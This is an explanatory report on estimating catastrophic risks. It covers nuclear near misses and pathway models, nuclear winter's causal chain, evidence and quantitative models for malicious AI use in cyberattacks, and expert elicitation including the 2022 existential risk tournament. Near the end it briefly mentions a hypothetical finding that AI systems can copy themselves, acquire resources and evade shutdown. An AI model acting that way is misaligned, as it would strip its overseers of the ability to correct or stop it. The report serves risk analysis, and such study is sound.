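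Analysts can study near misses to learn how close each one came and which safeguard stopped it, but people disagree about how to interpret them. The last switch on the Goldsboro bomb held, which can be read as the design working, since engineers install several safeguards because some may fail. It is equally reasonable to conclude that the bomb had become far more dangerous than its designers intended, because only one safeguard still worked. To decide between these readings, an engineer would have to know how often that type of switch fails in a crash and whether the same impact could disable several safeguards together. The 1960 alarm supports the conclusions that the warning system's stated confidence was far too high and that the officers who checked its report were able to correct it.

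In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, Booker gives the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan as an example of the same disagreement on a larger scale. Waltz takes the history of the nuclear age as evidence that deterrence succeeds, while Sagan takes it as evidence that deterrence is prone to failure. Booker attributes this to wishful thinking on both sides. That may be too harsh, because two unbiased people could also disagree. Eighty years without a nuclear war are compatible with a low risk, but they would also happen about one time in five if the risk were 2% a year.

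A near miss should raise the estimated risk to the extent that near misses would be more common in a dangerous world than in a safe one. If serious false alarms were four times as common at the 2% rate as at the 0.1% rate, one alarm would raise an assessor's confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 80%. But the factor of four is a guess, and an assessor who thought that vigilant and careless countries had equally many false alarms would use a factor of one and leave the estimate unchanged.

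The people in charge during a crisis can disagree about how close they came to war. President Kennedy later told an adviser that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 he had put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at no more than 1 in 100 when he looked back 26 years later. Averaged over eighty years, Kennedy's estimate for this one crisis adds about half a percentage point to the yearly risk, and Bundy's adds at most about a hundredth of a point. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* adds that neither man knew, when he made his estimate, that a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. They may have allowed for such surprises, so it is not clear that knowing about the submarine would have changed either estimate.

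### Multiplying the steps to war

Pathway models make use of what analysts know about safeguards and procedures. They divide a route to war into steps, estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. A much simplified model of war by false alarm might use these invented numbers:

- a serious false alarm happens once every five years (0.2 a year)
- 5% of these alarms happen during a crisis
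- in a crisis, officers fail to identify 10% of them as false in time
- leaders who believe the alarm order a launch 10% of the time

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.0001, or one war in 10,000 years. Engineers use the same approach for nuclear power stations. Its main advantage is that every assumption is visible and open to challenge. Radar experts, for example, can examine the first number without having a view on the psychology of presidents. The model is also useful for comparing measures even when the result is wrong, because halving any of the four halves the risk from this route.

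The usual mistake is to treat the steps as independent. In a crisis, officers and leaders expect an attack and have less time, so officers may be slower to recognise a false alarm and leaders may be readier to launch. If the last two figures were 30% instead of 10%, the result would be nine times as high. The near-miss record helps little here, because most false alarms happened in calm periods, when people behave differently. The total also covers only one route, and a complete model would need a similar calculation for all seven classes.

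Baum and colleagues built a detailed model of many such scenarios and concluded that analysts can quantify the probability of nuclear war. They did not produce a number because the analysis required was too large for one paper. Studies of nuclear terrorism have produced numbers, but these conflict. One puts the chance of an attack within a decade at 29%, while another puts the chance of success at less than one in a million per attempt. These figures measure different things, but no plausible number of attempts would reconcile them. Calculated estimates can therefore differ as much as the hunches that experts give in surveys.

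### The chance that the argument is wrong

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill everything that breathes air. Their calculations showed that this was virtually impossible, and the test went ahead. For anyone judging the decision at the time, the main danger was that the physicists had made a mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), put this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind an estimate is sound. The probability in a scientific report is then only P(X | A), the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

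P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader's estimate of the total risk is then about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

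A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is a low estimate for the report. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that, if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, scientists would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, give the wrong dose in 1–2% of cases. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

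An argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, the model built from that theory is inadequate, or the calculations contain a mistake. In the false-alarm example, the theory includes assumptions about how leaders respond to warnings, and the model is the list of four steps. If an analyst is 99% sure of the theory, 90% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure of the arithmetic, the chance that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.99, or 88%. Suppose the yearly risk from false alarms would be 0.5% if the argument were wrong. The original estimate of 0.01% a year then rises to about 0.07%.

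The correction hardly changes larger estimates. If the same doubts applied to the 1.2% from Laplace's rule, the result would be 1.1%. The correction matters when a report gives a tiny probability for an enormous harm, as estimates of accidental war and human extinction typically do.

Doubt about the argument behind an estimate of one in a billion should raise the estimate, because nearly every alternative is higher. Similarly, doubt should lower an estimate close to certainty, while a middling estimate could move either way. A practical objection is that no argument is free of doubt, so the correction never ends. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that all the support for it is flawed. That is good advice for particle physics, but it is harder to follow when estimating the risk of nuclear war. Two teams modelling accidental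 war would probably use the same public list of incidents and similar assumptions about leaders, and could be wrong for the same reason.

### From burning cities to famine

The harm from a nuclear war is at least as uncertain as its likelihood. Brian Toon, one of the scientists who introduced the idea of nuclear winter in 1983, lectured on it at Stanford in October 2026. According to the lecture announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), estimates of the deaths range from none to everyone on Earth. Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions by destroying agriculture. Researchers can calculate the deaths from blast and burns fairly easily, but the larger number of possible deaths from hunger is hard to predict.

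One reason for the gap is that governments built their models to plan attacks. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed that an atomic explosion breaks windows over an area nearly 16 times as large as the area of serious structural damage. Cold War planners did not consider injuries from glass militarily significant, so their models largely left them out. The Pentagon's current models still omit economic, political and social effects, and the agency responsible told the National Academies that it was waiting for a requirement to include them.

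The most thorough recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested. Its committee set out four scenarios for other researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles, and some assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals. The committee thought it more realistic that they would fire about half. It did no modelling of its own, gave no death toll for any scenario, and left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its remit.

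The report traces the causes that lead from explosion to hunger, starting with fire. Heat from the explosion ignites whatever will burn, sometimes kilometres away, before the blast wave arrives. The blast may put out some flames, but it also breaks buildings open, starts new fires and leaves smouldering rubble. Nobody understands well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. The cities that burned in the Second World War are poor guides because building materials and fire safety have changed.

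The next link is smoke, whose height matters as much as its quantity. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. If a fire is intense enough to push soot into the stratosphere, the soot can stay for years and block sunlight over much of the world. Existing models of urban fires are often too crude to predict whether soot will reach the stratosphere. The proportion of black soot to other carbon particles is also highly uncertain, and it affects how much sunlight the smoke absorbs and how high it rises.

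Scientists understand the next link, how the climate responds to a given amount of soot, relatively well. They are less confident about the effects on crops, trade and human behaviour. The committee noted the paradox that policy makers most need to know about the most uncertain parts of the chain. The errors also multiply from link to link. If each of four links were uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the final result would typically be uncertain by a factor of about nine, and by a factor of 81 if all the errors went the same way.

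To reduce the uncertainty, the National Academies recommended that several teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. Each stage would pass upper and lower bounds on its results to the next. The comparison would show where the models disagree, but it would not reveal an error they all share, such as a wrong figure for how much of a modern city burns.

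Experts have drawn different conclusions from this evidence, as the title of Ross' *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate? Scientists Are Divided* (2025) indicates. The National Academies' 2023 study mentioned hundreds of millions of people at risk of starvation, while Toon's upper figures approach the world's population. Part of the difference comes from assumptions about what survivors would do. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term effects depend crucially on how the food system adapts, and calls for pilot field trials of growing food in simulated nuclear winter conditions. Adaptation could save many people if governments and trade kept working. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that they might not, because even a limited exchange could disrupt food, water, power and finance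 far from any explosion.

The Lancet Commission considered it possible that nuclear war could cause human extinction, but *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* denies that there is any credible scenario in which humans do not survive. Earlier fears that fallout or the loss of the ozone layer would kill everyone faded, and the paper reports that few scientists seem to regard nuclear winter as an extinction threat. Its position has some numerical support, since a famine that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million, which is 16,000 times the commission's threshold of 5,000 survivors. To argue for extinction, an assessor must explain why the remaining groups in every region would also die out, and the evidence for that is weaker than for any earlier link in the causal chain. But by the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, the conclusion that there is "no credible scenario"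 could also be mistaken, so the probability of extinction should be low but not zero.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, the UN's first such assessment since 1988. The panel will report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Its mandate includes the radiological effects that the American committee left out, as well as climate, agriculture, public health and the economy. The panel consulted governments and civil society in New York in April 2026, and its work was still in progress that November, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

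The panel may have trouble persuading sceptics of its neutrality. One of its deputy chairs, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb. The Japan Times reported that after the panel's first meeting in September 2025, he hoped it would show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". He is one of 21 members, but he was describing a result before the panel had done the research. The panel's mandate covers the effects of a nuclear war but not its probability, so even a convincing report would leave the Lancet Commission's successors to look elsewhere for an estimate of the probability.

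## Estimating harm from malicious AI when the record is short and changing

Unlike the nuclear record, the record on malicious AI covers only a few years but contains many events, from frauds using cloned voices to hacks of company networks. Assessors have to estimate future harm by combining several kinds of evidence, none of which measures it directly.

### Tests, trials, incidents and statistics

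Tests of what an AI system can do are the most plentiful evidence. Researchers give the system a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and count how many it completes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark of 40 exercises from security competitions. A leading model solved 12.5% of them in May 2024, and another solved 55% in autumn 2025. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, so they are good for tracking progress.

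A higher score on a capability test does not mean that more people are being harmed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe capabilities as sources of risk, not risks themselves. For harm to follow, somebody must want to cause it, get access to the system, choose a target and overcome the target's defences. Scores can also be too high because the test questions were in the model's training data, or too low because the testers failed to get its best work out of it. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a security competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

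Trials known as uplift studies come closer to measuring harm. One group attempts a task with an AI system and another with only the internet, so the difference in their success rates shows what the AI adds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that these trials are expensive and soon go out of date, because each one tests a particular model. They also tend to be small. If 2 of 20 people succeed with the internet alone and 4 of 20 with AI, the success rate has doubled, but a gap at least this large in the AI's favour would appear about one time in three even if the AI made no difference.

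Incident reports show that something has happened outside a laboratory, and sometimes how. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because the number of recorded incidents depends on both how many occur and what share victims report. If the true number of frauds doubled while the share reported rose from 5% to 10%, the recorded number would quadruple. Bengio and colleagues write that embarrassment and fear of further harm keep people and institutions from reporting AI-enabled fraud. Criminals rarely publicise their failures, so researchers seldom know what share of attempts succeed.

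Regulators, police forces and security companies also publish statistics on all attacks, whether or not they involved AI. These can show whether the total is rising but not why. They also conflict. In the sources that Murray and Quarks's team collected for 2024 and early 2025, estimates of the average ransom companies paid ranged from about $0.55 million to $2.73 million. Two sources put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, while a survey found that 56% had paid and recovered their data. The survey asked companies about their worst incident, which may explain part of the gap.

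### What the evidence showed by December 2025

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers evidence published before December 2025. Its findings on malicious use vary a good deal in strength.

Bengio and colleagues found clear evidence that criminal use of AI causes harm, but little evidence of how much. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. Surveys like this reach victims who never went to the police. In an experiment on cloned voices, listeners took the clone for the real speaker 80% of the time, which shows that the deception can work. Experts do not agree even roughly on how common AI-enabled extortion and sabotage are.

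The evidence that AI can manipulate people is strong in the laboratory and weak outside it. In one study of 1,242 people answering trivia questions, conversations with an AI system shifted their beliefs by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for conversations with other people. Bengio and colleagues concluded that real-world use was documented but not yet widespread. Only about 1% of the content social media platforms flagged as misleading was AI-generated. That figure may be too low, since it leaves out AI-generated content that nobody flagged or recognised as such. But there are good reasons to expect weaker effects outside the laboratory. A propagandist has to get people to read the material, and readers meet competing views and have more to lose by changing their minds.

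For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI. They were uncertain whether it had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, and judged its contribution separately for each trend:

| Trend between 2024 and 2025 | Judgement of AI's contribution |
|---|---|
| More phishing (fraudulent messages) and deepfakes | Very likely contributed |
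| Influence operations continuing at a high level | Likely contributed |
| More theft of data and passwords | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |
| Faster development of attack tools | Appears to have contributed, but probably secondary |

The judgements are firmest where AI clearly has the necessary ability and several sources have documented attackers using it. They are weaker for data theft, although some sources recorded steep increases in it. An 87% increase in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, for instance, could come from AI, better detection or changes in the criminal market. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. At that time, nobody had reported a real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish.

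Biological misuse has the largest gap between capability and recorded harm. One AI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Early uplift trials, which test how much AI improves people's performance, found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that a model without safeguards helped substantially. Because weapons research is dangerous and often illegal, these trials use harmless substitute tasks. Experts disagree about how much the need for equipment, materials and practical skill would still hold novices back.

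The absence of a known mass-casualty attack planned with AI is weak evidence about the risk of one. Four years without such an attack, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared, rule out only an annual probability above about 53% with 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The bound for nuclear war is much lower only because its record is twenty times as long. Biological attacks also have a longer record, but it comes from a period before attackers had AI tools.

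### The rise in attacks since September 2026

The record of cyberattacks changed quickly after the *International AI Safety Report* came out. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

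Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, the October total would have been about 1,600, more than eight times the spring level. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

Better reporting alone probably does not explain so large a jump. If the true number of breaches had stayed the same, organisations must have reported at most one in eight of them in the spring and then begun reporting a much larger share within months. But a count of reports can also jump if one break-in at a shared supplier leads hundreds of its customers to report. A sixteen-day total is especially sensitive to this, and it counts breaches by the date they were reported, which may be weeks after the attacks.

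Even if attacks really rose eightfold, the count would not show how many of them AI caused. An attacker who used AI to write a message might have sent a similar one without it. Measuring AI's effect would require knowing how many attacks would have happened in the same months without these tools, which no regulator can observe. The timing of the rise and the British description of the attackers' methods make it likely that AI contributed, but they do not establish how much. A count of breaches also does not measure their severity, so the damage could have risen eightfold, or much less if most of the new victims lost little.

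These figures are more useful for revising a forecast of cybercrime than for judging the risk of extinction. They support the view that cheap tools can quickly increase the number of attacks. They are weak evidence about biological attacks, which, unlike computer intrusions, require materials and laboratory work.

### From a scenario to a simulated loss

A quantitative risk model sets out each link between capability and harm and assigns it a number. The research organisation SaferAI led work to develop one such method and apply it to cyberattacks.

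The modellers first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The methodology paper has 560 possible combinations, and the modellers discard those that are implausible or in which AI would hardly matter. For cyberattacks they kept nine, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

They then break each scenario into factors that specialists can estimate:

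expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As in the pathway models of nuclear war, the chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each stage. It can be small even when every stage is likely to succeed. Ten stages with a 76% chance each give an overall chance of 6.4%. If AI raised the chance at each stage to 80%, the overall chance would be 10.7%, an increase of two-thirds.

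The modellers next estimate a baseline without AI from past attacks, published statistics and specialists' corrections. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, Murray and colleagues estimated 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Together these give about $102 million of damage a year, most of it the victims' recovery costs rather than the ransom.

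The team checked the baseline against an outside estimate that criminals collected $813 million in ransoms in 2024. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as the members of these ten groups, the total would be about $600 million a year. This makes the baseline plausible, although errors in two factors could still cancel out.

To estimate uplift, the modellers ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. No data connect test scores to the number of attacks, so the modellers rely on expert judgement. Nine cybersecurity specialists made the estimates for ransomware against smaller companies, and language models acting as specialists made them for the other eight scenarios.

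Each answer is a range, and a computer combines the ranges by simulation. It draws one value for each factor, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this many thousands of times. The results show how probable each level of damage is. The modellers can then state, for example, the chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion, which they could not do from a single central estimate.

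With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where expected damage fell. The simulated specialists argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Leaving out rare, very large losses lowers the average even if the attacks have not changed, so the falls are weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

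In the one scenario that both groups judged, the human specialists expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated specialists did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The team advised against using its exact figures for decisions. Comparisons within the model deserve somewhat more trust, but eight of the nine scenarios rely on the simulated specialists, who gave the lower estimates.

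### Why the models remain hard to trust

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such models still lack. Several members of the SaferAI team published it with other researchers in September 2026, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. They consider benchmarks useful for showing that a capability exists, but much less useful for showing how likely or damaging its use would be. Incident data have the opposite weakness, because databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part in an attack.

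The baseline of attacks without AI is also disappearing as criminals adopt AI for ordinary work. Researchers could keep using older data, but cybercrime changes for other reasons too. One survey found that the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025. If AI doubled the number of ransoms paid over the same period, total payments would stay the same despite AI's effect. Loss of control over an AI system has no baseline without AI.

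Most models describe one way of attacking one kind of defender, while in practice both sides adapt. The SaferAI cyber model leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that attackers can use an AI system without working safeguards, and both choices raise the estimated damage. But its nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and it excludes wholly new kinds of attack, so it may underestimate the total harm, and nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

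Researchers usually test a doubtful model by comparing its forecasts with what happened. They can check a flood model against flood records, but there has been no AI catastrophe to compare with a model's forecasts. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial tests, such as changing one uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes. They also recommend building several models on different assumptions. Two models might disagree widely about total damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order, and a ministry could use that ranking to choose among them.

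Their most mathematical objection is to models that treat the factors as independent, which can also distort pathway models of nuclear war. The SaferAI model partly meets this objection by making each stage depend on the previous one and taking all the factors in a simulated run from the same expert. Modelling every connection is laborious, since five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45. Even with three factors, ignoring the connections can make an estimate look far more certain than it is.

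### Combining three uncertain numbers

Suppose that a panel wants to know how often malicious use of AI will cause a severe disaster of some particular kind. It has almost no data and settles on three estimates, all invented here:

- 10 serious attempts a year, with a range of 3 to 30
- a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds, with a range of 0.1% to 10%
- a 10% chance that a success causes severe harm, with a range of 2% to 50%

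Multiplying the central estimates gives 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 disasters a year, or one a century. The three lowest values give 0.00006 a year, or about one in 17,000 years, and the three highest give 1.5 a year. The top of this range is 25,000 times the bottom, so a minister could reasonably question its usefulness.

Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty if the three errors are independent. Suppose the panel is 90% sure of each range, with a 5% chance that the true value lies above it and 5% that it lies below. The chance that all three values lie above their ranges is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Much more likely, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

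The calculation is easiest in powers of ten. The number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of about 3 in either direction, which is 0.5 powers of ten. The chance of success could be wrong by a factor of 10, which is 1 power, and the chance of severe harm by a factor of 5, which is 0.7. Multiplying the extremes adds these up to 2.2 powers of ten, a factor of about 150. For independent errors of this kind, statisticians add the squares and take the square root:

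√(0.5² + 1² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.3

This is a factor of about 20, so the panel can be 90% sure that the rate lies between about 0.0005 and 0.2 a year.

By the same arithmetic, better information about the chance of success would narrow the range more than a complete count of attempts, though attempts may be easier to count. If the panel learned the exact number of attempts, the range would shrink only to about 0.0006 to 0.17. If research instead narrowed the chance of success to within a factor of two, the range would shrink to about 0.001 to 0.08.

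The three factors probably share causes, however. The release of a more capable model with weak safeguards could lead more people to try, help more of them succeed and make the successes more harmful. The panel's errors may also be connected, since a member who overrates AI is likely to overestimate all three factors. The errors then tend to run in the same direction and cancel less, so the range widens again. Analysts usually express the strength of such a link as a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for quantities that move exactly together.

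| Assumption about the three factors | Disasters a year, 90% range |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0005 to 0.2 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 0.00015 to 0.65 |
| Moving in lockstep | 0.00006 to 1.5 |

In the last row the extremes occur together, so the crude multiplication is correct. The panel has no data to calculate the correlation, and 0.5 is invented, like the other numbers. But assuming zero correlation is also a choice, and it produces the narrowest of the three ranges.

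The central estimate can also mislead. If the panel simulated the three factors as independent, half the results would be below 0.01 a year, but a few very high results would raise the average to about 0.05. Expected harm, which the Lancet Commission used to score its threats, depends on the average. A panel that multiplied the harm of a disaster by the central 0.01 would understate the expected harm about fivefold, and by more if the factors share causes.

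## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities, and checking them

The panel in that example could invent its three numbers, but a real panel has to ask people for them where records are lacking. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists and combining them. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s.

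### From choosing the experts to a second estimate

Organisers of a study first choose whom to ask. For nuclear war, they might want historians of past crises, officers who have worked with warning systems and specialists on each pair of rival states, since people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Many studies also recruit superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records but may know little about the subject. Those records come mostly from questions with answers due within a year or two. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes the tournaments that produced them, in which an American intelligence agency funded five university teams from 2011 to 2015 to forecast matters such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

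The organisers then define the event. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues judge a question by whether a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will there be a nuclear war by 2045?" fails, because the clairvoyant might foresee a single warhead hitting a ship and not know whether that counts. "Will nuclear weapons kill at least ten million people before 2045?" comes closer to passing, although the organisers still need to specify whether deaths from famine count.

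Each expert next writes down an estimate and the reasons for it in private. Privacy matters because few people will say 0.1% once a famous colleague has said 10%. In the Delphi method, a facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, including the reasoning behind unusual answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the facilitator repeats the exercise until the answers settle. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds usually take three to four months. A safety assessment of five American nuclear power stations took several hundred experts and several years.

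The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant. Experts first give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see one another's answers and debate them openly with a facilitator present, which is meant to bring out evidence and expose misreadings of the question. Each expert then makes a second and final estimate in private. The experts don't have to agree, because the facilitator combines their final estimates mathematically.

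### Five answers and three averages

The formula used to combine experts' estimates can matter more than anything the experts say in the discussion. Suppose five experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%. The mean is 14.2%, with 12 points coming from one person. The median, the middle answer, is 3%.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 60% becomes 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and 1% becomes about 0.0101. The analyst multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root, which gives 0.055. As a probability, that is 0.055/1.055, or 5.2%.

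| The five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 60% | 14.2% | 3% | 5.2% |
| The 60% becomes 10% | 4.2% | 3% | 3.2% |
| The 1% becomes 0.0001% | 14.0% | 3% | 0.9% |

One very high estimate can raise the mean a lot, but one very low estimate barely changes it. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both, and a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero. Neither kind of outlier changes the median. This protects the result from someone who misread the question, but it also means the result won't reflect an extreme answer from the only person who understood it.

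If a panel thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the mean of their answers, because that is the probability its belief implies. The mean is also the right figure for calculating expected harm. If the experts have the same information and differ only through random error, the median or the mean will do. If each expert knows something the others do not, a formula that pushes the combined answer further from the starting assumption can do better. Tetlock and colleagues compared a formula of this kind with simple averaging on real forecasts. The formula did better over five and ten years, but the simple average did slightly better over 25. Whichever formula the panel uses, it should still ask the fifth expert why the answer was 60%, and publishing all five answers lets readers apply their own formula.

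### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the Lancet Commission's figures for extinction, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute says 169 people took part, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar swaps the last two numbers in an overview of the AI results. This must be a slip, because the same overview includes answers from 88 superforecasters.

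Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and forecast again. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The published medians come from the fourth and final stage.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all living people within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the medians for 2100.

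| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Many participants doubted that a nuclear war could reach everyone, because some people live in the Arctic or on remote Pacific islands that nobody would target. Participants disagreed about how severe a nuclear winter would be, which probably explains why superforecasters and experts were much further apart on nuclear extinction than on nuclear catastrophe.

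The specialist medians come from small groups. Only 13 nuclear specialists answered, so their median of 8% is the seventh-highest answer, and recruiting two or three different people could have changed it noticeably. About 30 people answered as AI specialists.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for the distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, a method known as reciprocal scoring. People who did this well gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists, though the latter group had only five members. These scores do not show that the lower estimates are more accurate, because knowing what one's colleagues think is a different skill from knowing how dangerous AI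 is. The superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years.

### Why few minds changed

The organisers hoped that argument would bring the groups closer together, and they paid for persuasive explanations. After four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this puzzling if the participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were trying to confirm what they already believed, on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

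Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, by which time the original reasoning was no longer fresh. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. The dropout rates quoted there were 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, so many of the people who were supposed to persuade each other had left.

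The groups also differed from the start in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about human extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for volunteers on the movement's forum, probably contributed to this difference. The experts' 3% therefore comes from AI specialists who were willing to spend a summer debating extinction, and specialists as a whole may think differently.

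A follow-up project tested whether better discussion would narrow the disagreement. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about it in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The project brought together 22 people from the two extremes, one side putting the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. Each person spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The gap between the two sides hardly closed, although Karger judged that by the end they understood each other's arguments.

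The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would settle their disagreement. The best question they found was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point, which suggests that the next few years of data are unlikely to produce agreement. An independent finding that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown would have changed both sides' estimates. The sceptics said it would raise theirs tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

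Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics a 30% chance. These figures are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones, because "very bad" included outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the world's population. Still, the groups' estimates differed by a factor of 250 for this century and by only a third for the millennium, so they agree that AI is dangerous in principle. In the tournament, people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear war. General beliefs about how well societies cope with shocks therefore seem to explain part of the gap, and findings about AI alone would not change those beliefs.

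Nuclear specialists and superforecasters were closer together in their estimates, but they disagreed about which base rate to start from. Some took the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe as zero, while others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team wrote that this choice changed the answer by a factor of ten or more. An analyst choosing a prior for eighty years without a war faces the same problem.

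### Two later surveys and their definitions

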